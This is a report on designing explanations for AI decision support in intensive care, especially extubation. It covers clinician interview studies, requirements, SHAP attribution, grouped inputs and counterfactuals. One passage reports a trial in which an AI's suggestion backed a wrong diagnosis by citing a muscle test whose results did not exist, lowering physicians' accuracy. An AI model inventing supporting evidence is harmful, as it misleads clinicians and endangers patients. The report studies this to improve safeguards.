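In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark and colleagues asked intensive-care staff how they communicate decisions. They interviewed three resident doctors and four nurses from one teaching hospital in Bristol, in two group sessions of about 35 minutes each. The study complements the interviews by Hughes and colleagues because no consultants took part, but much of the Bristol discussion was about discharge from intensive care rather than extubation.

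Handover between shifts was a common difficulty. One nurse said that changes of clinician slow everything down, and a doctor said that a new team wants to get to know the patient before making a decision. Another doctor, after time away, found it hard to work out a long-stay patient's current problem. Staff gathered the information from paper notes, discharge documents and more than one computer system. The outreach nurses, who see patients after they leave the unit, received no verbal handover.

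To make handover clearer, staff used SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse who calls a consultant between ward rounds might say:

- **Situation:** "I'm calling about bed six, who has just passed her breathing trial."
- **Background:** "She's 71 and has been ventilated for six days with pneumonia."
- **Assessment:** "Her oxygen and breathing are good, but her cough is weak and I'm suctioning her every hour."
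- **Recommendation:** "Please see her before anyone takes the tube out."

SBAR limits how much the nurse says and fixes the order, which helps with quantity and manner. It also separates the assessment from the recommendation, so the consultant can accept one and reject the other. A typical attribution chart contains no such assessment. One of the Bristol doctors suggested something closer to one, a flag that the patient was "being held up by brain and cardiovascular". Clark and colleagues recommend using organ systems in this way because clinicians already think and talk in those terms. They did not test the idea or measure whether SBAR improves handovers.

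Ward rounds and informal second opinions give colleagues a chance to object. One doctor described making a decision and then having someone point out a drug or an abnormal blood test the doctor had missed. The participants wanted something similar from software. One doctor was uncomfortable with a system recommending an action and preferred to see the data and decide. Another would trust a system more if it showed the factors supporting a decision than if it kept repeating that the patient was fit to leave. One worry was that a system offering three options would stop people from thinking of a fourth.

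One nurse said that if the vital signs suggested a patient no longer needed the ventilator, the team would almost have to give a rationale for continuing. This reverses the usual roles, because the clinicians would be explaining their decision in response to a prompt from the software. Such a prompt could be valuable for extubation, where otherwise nobody has to justify a delay.

One doctor expected few problems with trust because clinicians already "respectfully ignore" suggestions that don't fit the patient. This is probably too optimistic, since the physicians in the citation experiment described earlier were less likely to resist wrong advice when its sources seemed to support it.

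### Reasons to give to someone else

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive-care staff to imagine an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that the staff had not suspected. They then asked how the staff would judge the alarm and what they would want to know about the system.

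The clinicians saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. All ten wanted to know which clinically relevant features a prediction was based on and whether these agreed with current medical evidence. They accepted that a model would sometimes be wrong, provided they could see why, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history. The sample was small, and the researchers chose people who already knew about machine-learning tools.

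A clinician can justify a decision without having made it well. For example, a consultant who has already decided to extubate can use a chart of favourable factors to defend the decision without considering what might count against it. Legal worries could encourage this. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that doctors may order extra tests or refer patients to specialists partly to protect themselves against negligence claims, and a saved explanation could serve the same purpose.

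Clinicians may also prefer reasons that confirm what they already think. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, based on interviews with critical-care staff in Australia, reports that seven participants wanted explanations that fitted their mental model. A senior doctor preferred one explanation method because it "fits with my ground truth". Four participants said a plausible explanation could reinforce or challenge their view.

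### Written reasons, for doctors and for families

Free text is the explanation format most like a colleague's remark. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians compared text, visual markings and combinations of the two. They rated a written report combined with a box around the suspicious part of the image best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. This supports pairing text with something to check, rather than using text alone. For extubation, the equivalent might be a sentence about oxygenation beside a graph of the past two days.

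Good ratings did not protect the physicians from bad advice. Across all the formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

Patients and doctors seem to want somewhat different explanations. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. That makes sense if a patient's family mainly wants to know what has to change before a tube can come out. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that patients need a plain account of what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options, with the software's estimate kept distinct from the clinician's recommendation.

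A consultant therefore cannot simply show the family the tool's explanation, and fluent text makes doing so riskier. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 people used a skin-diagnosis tool that gave plain-language explanations. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a second account of the research, reports that the assistance generally improved accuracy among both clinicians and non-experts, so the harm came when the tool was wrong.

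### How a system differs from a colleague

Clinicians can question a colleague who explains a decision. In *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022) retell a story from 1977 about a chess program that played one type of endgame from a table of every possible position. Masters who could not beat it wanted to know its strategy, but the only answer available was "It's in the table." The researchers propose that being able to refute an explanation is enough to show that it was intelligible. By this standard, "her cough is weak" is intelligible because a consultant can listen to the cough and disagree. The consultant could not refute "Ventilator pressure contributed 0.12" at the bedside. A chat window would allow follow-up questions, but its answers help only if they depend on the model that made the prediction.

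A colleague also knows what the listener already knows. A nurse who remembers that the consultant saw the patient yesterday will mention only what has changed since. Software can look up the reader's role, but it usually has no record of what that person has seen or heard at the bedside. It may therefore show the same screen to a consultant who has been there all week and a doctor on a first night shift.

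Clinicians can also be held accountable for what they tell each other. A nurse who reports a cough without having heard it may have to answer for that, and colleagues will be slower to believe the nurse's next report. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet the clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with a system's errors. Better wording in explanations cannot make up for this lack of support, so the hospital has to decide who investigates a misleading explanation and who can withdraw the system.

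Colleagues and software differ less in how accurately their explanations describe the way a judgement arose. Slovic's stockbroker gave a fluent rationale for factors that had no detectable effect on his ratings, and doctors presumably do the same at times. But the broker was explaining his own judgements, whereas when developers attach a language model to a separate prediction model, the explanation may come from software that had no part in the prediction.

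Such text can include evidence that does not exist. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. One of these suggestions supported a wrong diagnosis by citing an electrical muscle test whose results the physicians had never received. The physicians with access to the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial does not separate the effect of the invented test from that of the wrong diagnosis. A colleague who cited a missing test would probably have had to produce the result.

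### Applying the maxims to a machine

The maxim of manner, that speakers should be clear, applies almost unchanged to machine-learning explanations. A hospital can check whether an explanation is clear by asking clinicians to read it and say in their own words what it means.

Software explanations should also aim to meet the maxims of quantity and relation, by giving as much information as the user needs and keeping it relevant. A speaker normally does this by judging the listener, so software needs a substitute for that judgement. Studies of which cues clinicians use can provide part of the substitute, if designers decide in advance what each role needs for each decision. The Bristol staff suggested another part, a short summary with more detail available on request.

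Speakers can also decline to answer, which teaching notes from the University of Washington call opting out, as when a nurse replies, "I've only just come on shift, ask Sam." A prediction model normally produces a score for every patient, however unusual. Some clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed suggested showing a prediction only when the model was very certain, which would be roughly equivalent to opting out.

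Grice's maxim of quality needs the most work because it depends on the speaker's sincerity, which a hospital cannot rely on in software. The hospital can instead require two checks. The first is whether each statement about the patient matches the record, which would have exposed the invented muscle test. The second is whether the stated reasons affected the prediction. If the text attributes a "not ready" score to the need for pure oxygen, a tester can lower the oxygen setting in the model's input and see whether the score changes. If the score doesn't change, the text is doubtful but not disproved, because another input may carry much the same information.

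Explanations that simplify the model can fail the second check. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians unanimously rejected if-then rules that approximated a ventilation model. They feared that the rules would create "false security" and that less expert users would learn unvalidated rules. They said that a note explaining that the rules were approximate would have taken up additional resources, which is another instance of Grice's conflict between quality and quantity.

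Finally, when a system omits something, designers have to prevent the inferences that a clinician would reasonably draw from a colleague's silence. For the York model, the screen has to state that the prediction does not take cough or secretions into account.

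## Turning the findings into requirements

A vendor cannot build software directly from the finding that experts chunk information, or from Grice's maxims. Jia and colleagues, the York team behind the extubation model, propose a way to derive requirements from such findings. They start with the five habits of experts described earlier, such as selecting and chunking information. They add four elements of good communication, adapted from Grice: information should be correct, sufficient, relevant and understandable. The team derives four requirements from the habits and elements together.

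| Requirement | Source in expert decision-making | Source in communication |
|---|---|---|
| Provide salient and timely information | Selecting information | Correct, sufficient and relevant information |
| Provide different types of explanation | None given | Being understandable |
| Provide different levels of abstraction | Chunking; recognising patterns | None given |
| Provide interactive explanations | Different experts may use different information | Communication is an ongoing process |

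Different types of explanation are useful because they help clinicians answer different questions. A consultant can use an attribution chart to check whether the model used sensible inputs, but can't easily tell from it how changing one of them would alter the prediction. A counterfactual shows this. Jia and colleagues suggest that clinicians may prefer counterfactuals for data from patient records and saliency maps for images.

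To illustrate levels of abstraction, they sort their model's 25 inputs into six groups: acid-base balance, oxygenation, ventilation, circulation, psychological state and general patient information. They propose adding up the contributions within each group, so that a consultant sees one figure for oxygenation. But the sum can hide disagreement between inputs in the same group. If a low oxygen setting adds 0.2 to the case for extubation and falling blood oxygen subtracts 0.2, the total for oxygenation is zero, the same as for a group with no influence, although a consultant would want to know about the disagreement.

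### Gaps in the York derivation

None of the elements behind "salient and timely" concerns time, so the support for timeliness has to come from workplace studies. Hughes and colleagues, for example, found that many decisions wait for a ward round. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, the Australian interview study by Rahman and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. Ten of its 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses wanted a system to present useful data, such as trends in vital signs, at the right time. The researchers warn that alerts that come too early or too late can make clinicians more anxious. They advise each hospital to settle the timing with its own experienced clinicians, because it depends on the hospital's patients and resources.

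The same requirement leaves out correctness. Jia and colleagues list correct information among the requirement's sources, but a false reason can still be "salient" and "timely". A hospital should therefore require correctness separately, using the two checks described in the previous section, one against the patient's record and one against the model.

Two of the five expert habits, using contextual cues and reflecting on the decision, lead to no requirement in the written argument. Jia and colleagues do remark that an attribution chart can help clinicians recognise contextual cues. Omitting reflection seems more serious, because reflection is how clinicians catch mistakes, whether their own or the system's.

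Reflection is especially important because requirements derived from expert behaviour may preserve experts' errors, such as the excess caution about extubation mentioned earlier. The risk is small when designers copy only how experts organise information. For example, grouping measurements as consultants do makes an explanation quicker to read without committing anyone to the consultants' conclusions. Limiting the explanation to the cues consultants already use is riskier, because if the consultants are overcautious, those cues may mainly give them reasons to delay extubation.

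Clinicians may not object to this, since 12 of the 14 Australian participants linked their trust in a tool to whether it agreed with their own thinking. Designers can still use experts to identify candidate cues, but they should check these against patients' outcomes where they exist. They should also require the explanation to show evidence against the system's advice, so that the clinician has something to reflect on.

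Finally, the York paper includes "the right amount of support" and "not diluting" the expert's judgement only as aims of evaluation. Jia and colleagues plan to test whether their explanations achieve these aims by measuring how well clinicians perform and what they understand about the system. There is some logic in keeping the aims separate from the four requirements, because a designer can put a trend on a screen but can't guarantee its effect on a consultant's judgement. But the hospital is buying the system for that effect, and should reject a display that meets all four requirements but makes consultants worse at spotting patients who are about to fail. Both aims therefore belong in the specification, as requirements on the decisions clinicians make with the system.

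Jia and colleagues say that their four requirements are general and need refining for each system, in addition to the usual analysis of the task and the workplace. A hospital that copied the requirements unchanged into a contract would have no way to test whether a system met them.

### Requirements reached by other routes

Other researchers have asked clinicians what they want. For *Human-centered XAI* (2021), Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues took 20 kinds of information from the literature on medical explanations and asked six experienced Dutch paediatricians to rate their importance. The paediatricians were given an invented case of a seven-year-old girl with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They first rated how important each kind of information was when they explained their own diagnosis to a colleague or the girl's mother, then how important it was when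 they received an explanation from a decision support system.

For explanations from the system, seven items received only ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5, whether or not the system agreed with the paediatrician:

- the information the system used
- the evidence for the diagnosis
- the evidence against it
- other conceivable diagnoses
- how certain the system was
- what further information would make it more certain
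- how well it had performed on similar cases

Ratings like these are not much help in deciding what to leave out, because each of the 20 items received the top rating from at least one paediatrician. Yet the researchers warn that showing everything at once could encourage over-reliance. All the paediatricians wanted the system to show evidence against its diagnosis, but not all of them thought it important to mention such evidence when explaining their own diagnosis to someone else. This matters for the York derivation, because a designer who copied how doctors explain decisions to each other could leave out something that doctors want from software.

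Schoonderwoerd and colleagues turned the 20 items into 12 design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems. Each pattern states what the user needs to know and gives an example screen. The pattern for evidence shows separate totals for and against the diagnosis, with the individual factors underneath, because opposing contributions can cancel out when they are added together. The same six paediatricians rated the patterns mostly favourably, but the study did not measure whether the patterns improved diagnoses.

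In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023) started from a working prototype that predicted heart attacks from patients' past diagnoses. In an online experiment, 41 healthcare workers, mostly nurses and doctors, estimated a patient's risk, saw the system's advice and then gave a final estimate. Each participant did this for two patients and saw an explanation of the advice for only one of them.

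The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved from their first answer toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. The median was 0.33 with the explanation and 0.12 without. For someone who first estimated a risk of 40% and received advice of 100%, that would mean a final estimate of about 60% with the explanation and 47% without. But the system's advice was correct in every case, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation helped people tell good advice from bad. Participants followed the system more when it gave an explanation, but they did not report significantly more trust in it.

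Participants also complained that the explanation showed too much at once, used confusing diagnostic codes and slowed them down, yet some wanted more information about the patient. Panigutti and colleagues responded by revealing the explanation in steps. A doctor first sees a list of patients with their risks, and can then ask for basic details, a one-sentence explanation, a timeline of the relevant diagnoses and finally the full history. Ten members of the research team judged the new version easier to use, but no clinicians tested it.

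Many participants had also asked how reliable the advice was. The redesign could not show this because the underlying model and explanation method did not produce reliability information, which is a good reason to write the requirements before choosing a model.

Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) ran a Delphi study with a broader group, surveying experts in rounds and revising the questions each time. Their paper, *Explainable AI*, shares its main title with the 2017 paper mentioned earlier. Of the 135 clinicians, developers and researchers they invited, 39 took part, 32 of them in the final round. An attribute counted as "important and critical" if at least 80% of participants rated it 5 or more out of 7, and "desirable but not essential" if 60% to 80% did.

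Communicating uncertainty (91%) and being faithful to the model (84%) counted as critical. Interactivity, one of the four York requirements, reached 75% and so counted only as desirable. Two more high ratings from the 32 participants would have made it critical. When the same experts compared sample explanations, they often asked for more interaction. The ratings also reflect both usefulness and feasibility. Explanations of causes, for example, were rated only desirable partly because developers considered them hard to produce.

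The table compares the results on five points. For the Australian interviews, it gives the number of participants, out of 14, who raised each point unprompted or in discussion, so a low number does not mean the others disagreed.

| The explanation should | Jia and colleagues | Schoonderwoerd and colleagues | Panigutti and colleagues | Kyrimi and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
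| Show how certain the prediction is | Not among the four | Important to all | Requested but not built | Critical | 6 of 14 |
| Limit what it shows | Required | Advised by the researchers | Main aim of the redesign | Desirable | 7 of 14 |
| Give more on request | Required | Possible in some patterns | Main aim of the redesign | Desirable | 7 of 14, who wanted optional explanations |
| Arrive at the right moment | Required | Not studied | Not studied | Not rated | 10 of 14 |
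| Show evidence against the advice or the user's view | Not among the four | Important to all | Not a main theme | Desirable | Not a main theme |

Certainty is the clearest addition to the York list, but the studies differ on how to express it. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues began with a percentage but replaced it with five levels in words, because users might take 50% for a random guess even when every other diagnosis was less likely. In contrast, one of Panigutti's participants wanted to know how likely a heart attack was "in %", and some of the Australian staff suggested percentages or confidence intervals. The objection to percentages is weaker for extubation because there are only two outcomes, so a 50% chance of success means that failure is equally likely.

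The studies also conflict over faithfulness. The Australian participants mostly didn't mind when two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate, which it always was in the scenarios they saw. A clinician at the bedside doesn't yet know whether an alert is accurate and may use the reasons to find out, so the Delphi experts were probably right to treat faithfulness as critical.

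No single explanation is likely to suit everyone. The Australian staff thought junior clinicians would need explanations more than senior ones, and the Dutch paediatricians all expected to need less explanation as they got used to a system. Mingels and Penders found that information needs varied with the clinician's role and setting. The clinicians in their study mostly wanted to know how to use and act on an output, while the AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. *It depends* (2024), based on design sessions with 13 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya, also concludes that designers have to adapt explanations to the type of clinic, the user's expertise and the situation.

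All of this evidence comes from few people. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2025), in *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*, found 11 published hospital projects that involved health professionals in developing explainable decision support tools. Only four involved them before the design began, and two of those consulted just two people each at that stage. A hospital can use the published lists to avoid forgetting something, but it still needs to consult its own staff.

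### Making a requirement testable

A testable requirement has six parts: the user, the decision, the moment, the content, the measure and the pass mark. The first three tie the requirement to a particular use, because needs vary so much. The content is what the explanation must convey, the measure is how to test it, and the pass mark is the result that is good enough.

Here is a bad requirement of a kind that could easily end up in a contract:

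> The dashboard shall display SHAP values for all 25 inputs in real time so that clinicians can trust its predictions.

The requirement is less precise than it sounds because it specifies a technique without saying what anyone should learn from it. Showing all 25 inputs makes the important ones less salient. "In real time" describes the computer's speed, but a consultant may not look at the screen until the next ward round. The stated goal is trust, which a persuasive explanation can win even when the prediction is wrong. The requirement also has no pass mark, so the vendor would meet it by installing the chart.

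To repair it, the hospital has to ask what the chart was for. Suppose the answer is that consultants want to know why a patient's score has changed since they last looked. The requirement could then read:

When a consultant opens the record of a patient whose score has changed from "not ready" to "ready" since the last ward round, the screen shall show which group of measurements contributed most to the change, with the group's earlier and current values. In a test on 20 past cases, 12 consultants shall identify that group within 15 seconds in at least 90% of viewings. Restoring the group's earlier values in the model shall reverse at least half of the change in the score in at least 18 of the 20 cases.

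The developers can still use SHAP if it passes. The last sentence is a check on faithfulness, which could also expose a problem with the content. If many small changes across several groups had raised the score, no single group would account for half of the change, and the hospital would have to let the screen show that.

The three requirements below for the extubation tool use the same six parts. The first covers what to show, the second when to show it, and the third whether showing it helps consultants reject bad advice. The numbers are illustrative.

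| Part | Show what matters | Show it in time | Help reject bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Consultant leading a ward round | Bedside nurse | Consultant |
| Decision | Whether to extubate before the next round | Whether to call the consultant before the next round | Whether to follow a "ready" recommendation |
| Moment | On opening the patient's record during the round | Within 15 minutes of the score changing to "ready" between 8am and 6pm; overnight changes wait for the morning round | Before confirming the decision |
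| Content | At most three groups of measurements, with trends over 48 hours, and a statement that the score ignores cough and secretions | What has changed since the last round, and a reminder to check cough and secretions | The strongest evidence for and against extubation, side by side, and the estimated chance of success |
| Measure | 12 consultants view 20 past cases for 30 seconds each, then name the main reason for the score and what it ignores | Eight weeks of use: delivery times from the system's log, and nurses' answers on whether they could still act | Consultants' decisions on 40 past patients whom the system called ready, 20 of whom failed extubation, with and without the explanation |
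| Pass mark | Both answers right in at least 216 of 240 viewings | 95% of messages on time; nurses say yes for at least 80% | Consultants reject wrong advice at least 10 percentage points more often with the explanation, and accept right advice at most 5 points less often |

Much of the content comes from the findings. The 48-hour period is how far back consultants told Hughes and colleagues they usually think, and the statement about cough and secretions addresses a known gap in the York model. The requirement to show evidence on both sides adds the reflection that the York derivation left out.

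The pass marks depend on how much harm the hospital is prepared to accept, so they cannot come from research on expertise. In the last column, for example, the hospital would accept a few more unnecessary days on the ventilator in return for fewer failed extubations. Another hospital might reasonably choose different numbers, but it should choose them before seeing the results. Each hospital also has to add any requirements from the rules for medical software.

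The requirement on rejecting bad advice covers only "ready" recommendations because the records contain an outcome only when the breathing tube was removed. If extubation failed after a "ready" recommendation, the advice was probably wrong, though a panel of clinicians should remove cases in which nobody could have foreseen the failure. For "not ready" recommendations, the panel would have to judge whether waiting was justified, and its members may share the habit of caution that the test is meant to detect.

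## Choosing what to show

The first of the sample requirements limits the screen to three groups of measurements, so someone has to decide which three. The work has four steps: choosing the items, grouping them, deciding how to display them, and checking where clinicians look. Standard explanation software only gives every input a number and leaves these steps to the developer. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 published evaluations, over 80% of which used methods of this kind, such as SHAP. The explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and confidence, but they often increased their mental effort and fitted poorly with clinical reasoning.

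### How attribution produces its numbers

SHAP takes its name from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction as the winnings. The software starts from the average prediction, adds the patient's input values one at a time, and credits each input with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Because the credit depends on the order in which inputs are added, the software averages each input's credit over every possible order.

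In an invented example, a model uses two inputs, the oxygen setting and the result of a breathing trial, to estimate whether a patient is ready for extubation. It gives the average patient a 50% chance. For one patient, the oxygen setting alone raises the estimate to 62%, the trial result alone raises it to 58%, and the two together raise it to 80%.

| Order | Credit to oxygen setting | Credit to breathing trial |
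|---|---|---|
| Oxygen setting first | 12 points | 18 points |
| Breathing trial first | 22 points | 8 points |
| Average | 17 points | 13 points |

The two averages add up to 30 points, exactly the gap between 50% and 80%. This makes the method attractive, because it leaves no part of the prediction unexplained.

With 25 inputs, the formula in *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) requires about 16.8 million comparisons for each input, so programs usually estimate the values or take shortcuts. They also need a rule for treating an input as unknown. Some programs fill in values that are likely given the patient's other inputs, but then an input can get credit just because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Others ignore such correlations, which is quicker but can involve combinations of values that no real patient would have. The same prediction can therefore come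 with different reasons depending on the method, so a hospital should ask the vendor which method its product uses.

The York team's method, DeepLift, calculates its numbers differently, by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity for a reference input. But it still gives each input a positive or negative number, so most of the problems below apply to it too.

### The trouble with a ranked list

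Developers typically show these numbers in a bar chart, largest at the top. A chart of all 25 has several faults for an expert.

Related inputs share credit. The York model's inputs include systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, and the mean can be estimated from the other two. If blood pressure as a whole contributed 0.12, the chart might show three bars of 0.04, all ranked below an unrelated input with 0.05. Jullum and colleagues point out that interpreting such a chart requires knowing how the inputs depend on one another, which becomes overwhelming with more than a few inputs.

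Ranking by size also separates information that doctors read together. The oxygen setting might come first and the blood oxygen level ninth, although a doctor can't interpret either very well without the other.

A feature's contribution to a prediction has no obvious clinical meaning. A consultant cannot tell from "Heart rate, −0.02" whether the heart rate is abnormal. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of cardiovascular staff, participants liked SHAP charts but asked for normal ranges, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without someone to explain them.

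Clinicians in two studies preferred shorter charts. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 30 of 39 nurses and physicians preferred to see only the top few inputs. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, four physicians and four nurses saw a chart of the top seven inputs and a chart of all of them, and both groups chose the top seven. But shortening the list worsens the problem of shared credit. Three blood pressure bars of 0.04 each could all fall below the cutoff, and the consultant would then see nothing about blood pressure.

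### Grouping the inputs, and what the groups can hide

Jia and colleagues propose grouping the inputs, which solves much of this, but opposite contributions within a group can cancel out when they are added. The table illustrates this with invented contributions for their six groups. In this example, a higher score means that the patient is more likely to be ready, the opposite of the York model's score. The average score is 0.50 and this patient's is 0.72.

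| Group | Inputs | For extubation | Against | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid-base balance | pH and carbon dioxide in the blood | +0.03 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Oxygenation | Oxygen setting, oxygen flow, blood oxygen saturation and pressure | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Ventilation | Nine inputs, including ventilator pressures, breathing rates and the breathing trial | +0.20 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| Circulation | Heart rate and three blood pressures | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
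| Psychological state | Sedation score | +0.03 | 0 | +0.03 |
| General information | Age, weight, gender, ethnicity, type of admission | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Total | 25 inputs | +0.45 | −0.23 | +0.22 |

A chart of the sums would show a strong bar for ventilation and nothing for oxygenation or circulation. That is fair for circulation, because none of its inputs made much difference. But the oxygenation group contains the two largest contributions in the model, which nearly cancel when added. Staff turned the oxygen down to 40% this morning, which added 0.14 to the score, and the patient's blood oxygen has been falling ever since, which subtracted 0.15. A ranked list, despite its faults, would have put both at the top.

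To avoid this, the designer can rank the groups by how much their inputs moved the score in either direction. Oxygenation then comes first at 0.30 and ventilation second at 0.23, while no other group exceeds 0.05. The screen could show the two oxygenation bars separately, next to a sentence such as "Oxygen setting reduced to 40%; saturation down from 97% to 91% since then." A consultant would see at once that the patient may not be coping with the change.

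Jia and colleagues cite an extubation model from Taiwan as a precedent for adding up contributions, but it is a weak one. Pai, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable machine learning approach to predict extubation in critically ill ventilated patients*, trained their model on data from 5,940 patients and sorted its 20 inputs into four clinical domains. Fluid balance accounted for 0.425 of the model's total reliance on its inputs, consciousness for 0.284, ventilator measurements for 0.232 and heart rate for 0.045. These figures measure how much the model uses each domain across all patients, and they cannot cancel out because they have no direction. For single patients, Pai and colleagues showed the inputs separately. One fully conscious patient had only a 19% predicted chance of extubation because of high fluid intake and airway pressures, and the chart showed the inputs for and against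 extubation.

Developers can also treat each group as a single player and calculate its Shapley value directly. With six groups, this takes 32 comparisons per group instead of 16.8 million per input. Jullum and colleagues prove that the result equals the sum of the inputs' separate contributions if the groups are statistically independent and the model adds up a separate score for each group. Neither condition is likely to hold in intensive care, because a patient with poor oxygenation usually needs higher ventilator pressures, and a neural network can combine inputs from any group.

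The two calculations can then give different answers. Suppose a model adds 0.30 to the score only when the oxygen setting, the blood oxygen and the breathing trial are all known to be good. If credit is calculated for each input separately, each gets 0.10, so oxygenation gets 0.20 and ventilation 0.10. If credit is calculated for each group, each gets 0.15, because the bonus needs both groups. The first method can make a group look more important because it contains more inputs. Jullum and colleagues therefore prefer the second, but it still produces one number per group, so favorable and unfavorable findings about oxygenation can cancel out.

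There is no single correct way to group the inputs. PEEP, the pressure that the ventilator maintains between breaths, is a ventilator setting that staff adjust partly to improve oxygenation, so a designer could reasonably put it under either ventilation or oxygenation. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping inputs either by meaning or by how strongly they are correlated, and perhaps trying several groupings. For a bedside screen, designers should usually prioritise meaning, because clinicians have to recognise the groups. The hospital can ask its consultants to sort the inputs, then check where they disagree.

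Developers can also build the groups into the model. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network turns the inputs into clinical concepts and a second part makes the prediction from those concepts. Jia and colleagues plan something similar for extubation. They would use fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, to turn measurements into judgements about, for example, acid-base balance, and a neural network to turn those judgements into a probability. The patient in the table might then have "partly adequate" oxygenation. Because this judgement would be a step in the calculation, adding values together afterwards could not hide it, and a consultant who disagreed could identify it as the point of dispute. But developers have to define each concept first. Jia and colleagues note that such methods are less developed for patient records than for images, because a blood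 pressure is already meaningful to a doctor and it is less obvious how to group it with other measurements.

### Which changes could a clinician make?

Counterfactuals do not use contributions. The table lists the nine changes that moved the model's output for the York team's 78-year-old patient from 0.93 ("not ready") to 0.17. The last column, which is not from the York paper, gives a clinical reading of each change.

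| Input | Now | Counterfactual | Could a clinician change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen setting | 100% | 40% | Yes, directly |
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | Yes, directly |
| Ventilator mode | Machine does most of the work | Patient does more of the work | Yes, if the patient is breathing |
| Average airway pressure | 14 | 10 | Indirectly, through other settings |
| Sedation score | −1 (drowsy) | 0 (alert and calm) | Partly, by reducing sedation |
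| Breathing trial | No result | Completed | Staff can start one, but the patient has to complete it |
| Unaided breaths per minute | 0 | 24 | No, though lighter sedation may help |
| Heart rate | 119 | 110 | Not usefully |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | 124 | 118 | No, it depends on the lungs and the settings |

A clinician can directly set only three of the nine listed values, and setting them could be dangerous. In the counterfactual, the supplied oxygen falls by more than half but the oxygen pressure in the blood hardly changes. Doctors often judge how well the lungs are working by dividing the blood oxygen pressure by the fraction of oxygen supplied. This ratio is 124 for the patient and 295 in the counterfactual, so the lungs would have to work more than twice as well, but the list doesn't include this change. If a doctor simply turned the oxygen down to 40% today, the patient's blood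 oxygen would probably fall sharply.

Staff reduce the oxygen and pressure settings when they think a patient is recovering, so a model trained on past records may have learned to infer readiness partly from what staff had already decided. A junior doctor who changed the settings to match the counterfactual could then get a better score without the patient improving.

Jia and colleagues explain that counterfactual methods look for the smallest change that reverses the prediction, without changing fixed facts such as age. The smallest change for the model may not be the easiest or most likely one for a patient. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians. One objected that a counterfactual means looking at some other patient, and asked why it should be that patient. Some methods can produce several alternatives, which at least shows that more than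 one change could lead the model to predict "ready".

For extubation, the designer could divide the list into steps to consider, such as reducing sedation or starting a breathing trial, and signs to wait for, such as good blood oxygen on a lower setting. The designer should also rule out combinations that make no clinical sense. Even then, a reader cannot tell which of nine simultaneous changes mattered most. A counterfactual is therefore better as a description of a patient who is ready for extubation than as a list of instructions.

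### Comparing the forms

Studies that compare forms of explanation mostly measure which ones clinicians prefer or whether clinicians agree with the system. These results help rule out confusing designs but are less useful for finding one that improves decisions.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* is the largest direct comparison in this report of attribution, counterfactuals and rules. Its 39 participants looked at five synthetic patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate, and ranked the five measurements they considered most important. They then saw the three kinds of explanation in random order and could change their ranking after each. On average, participants changed the rank of 0.81 measurements after seeing an attribution chart, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. The comparison was not quite fair, because the attribution charts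 showed more measurements that could influence participants: the five largest contributions plus anything in the other two explanations. The study also had no correct ranking, so nobody knows whether the changes were improvements. Nearly half of the participants (18 of 39) wanted several kinds of explanation together.

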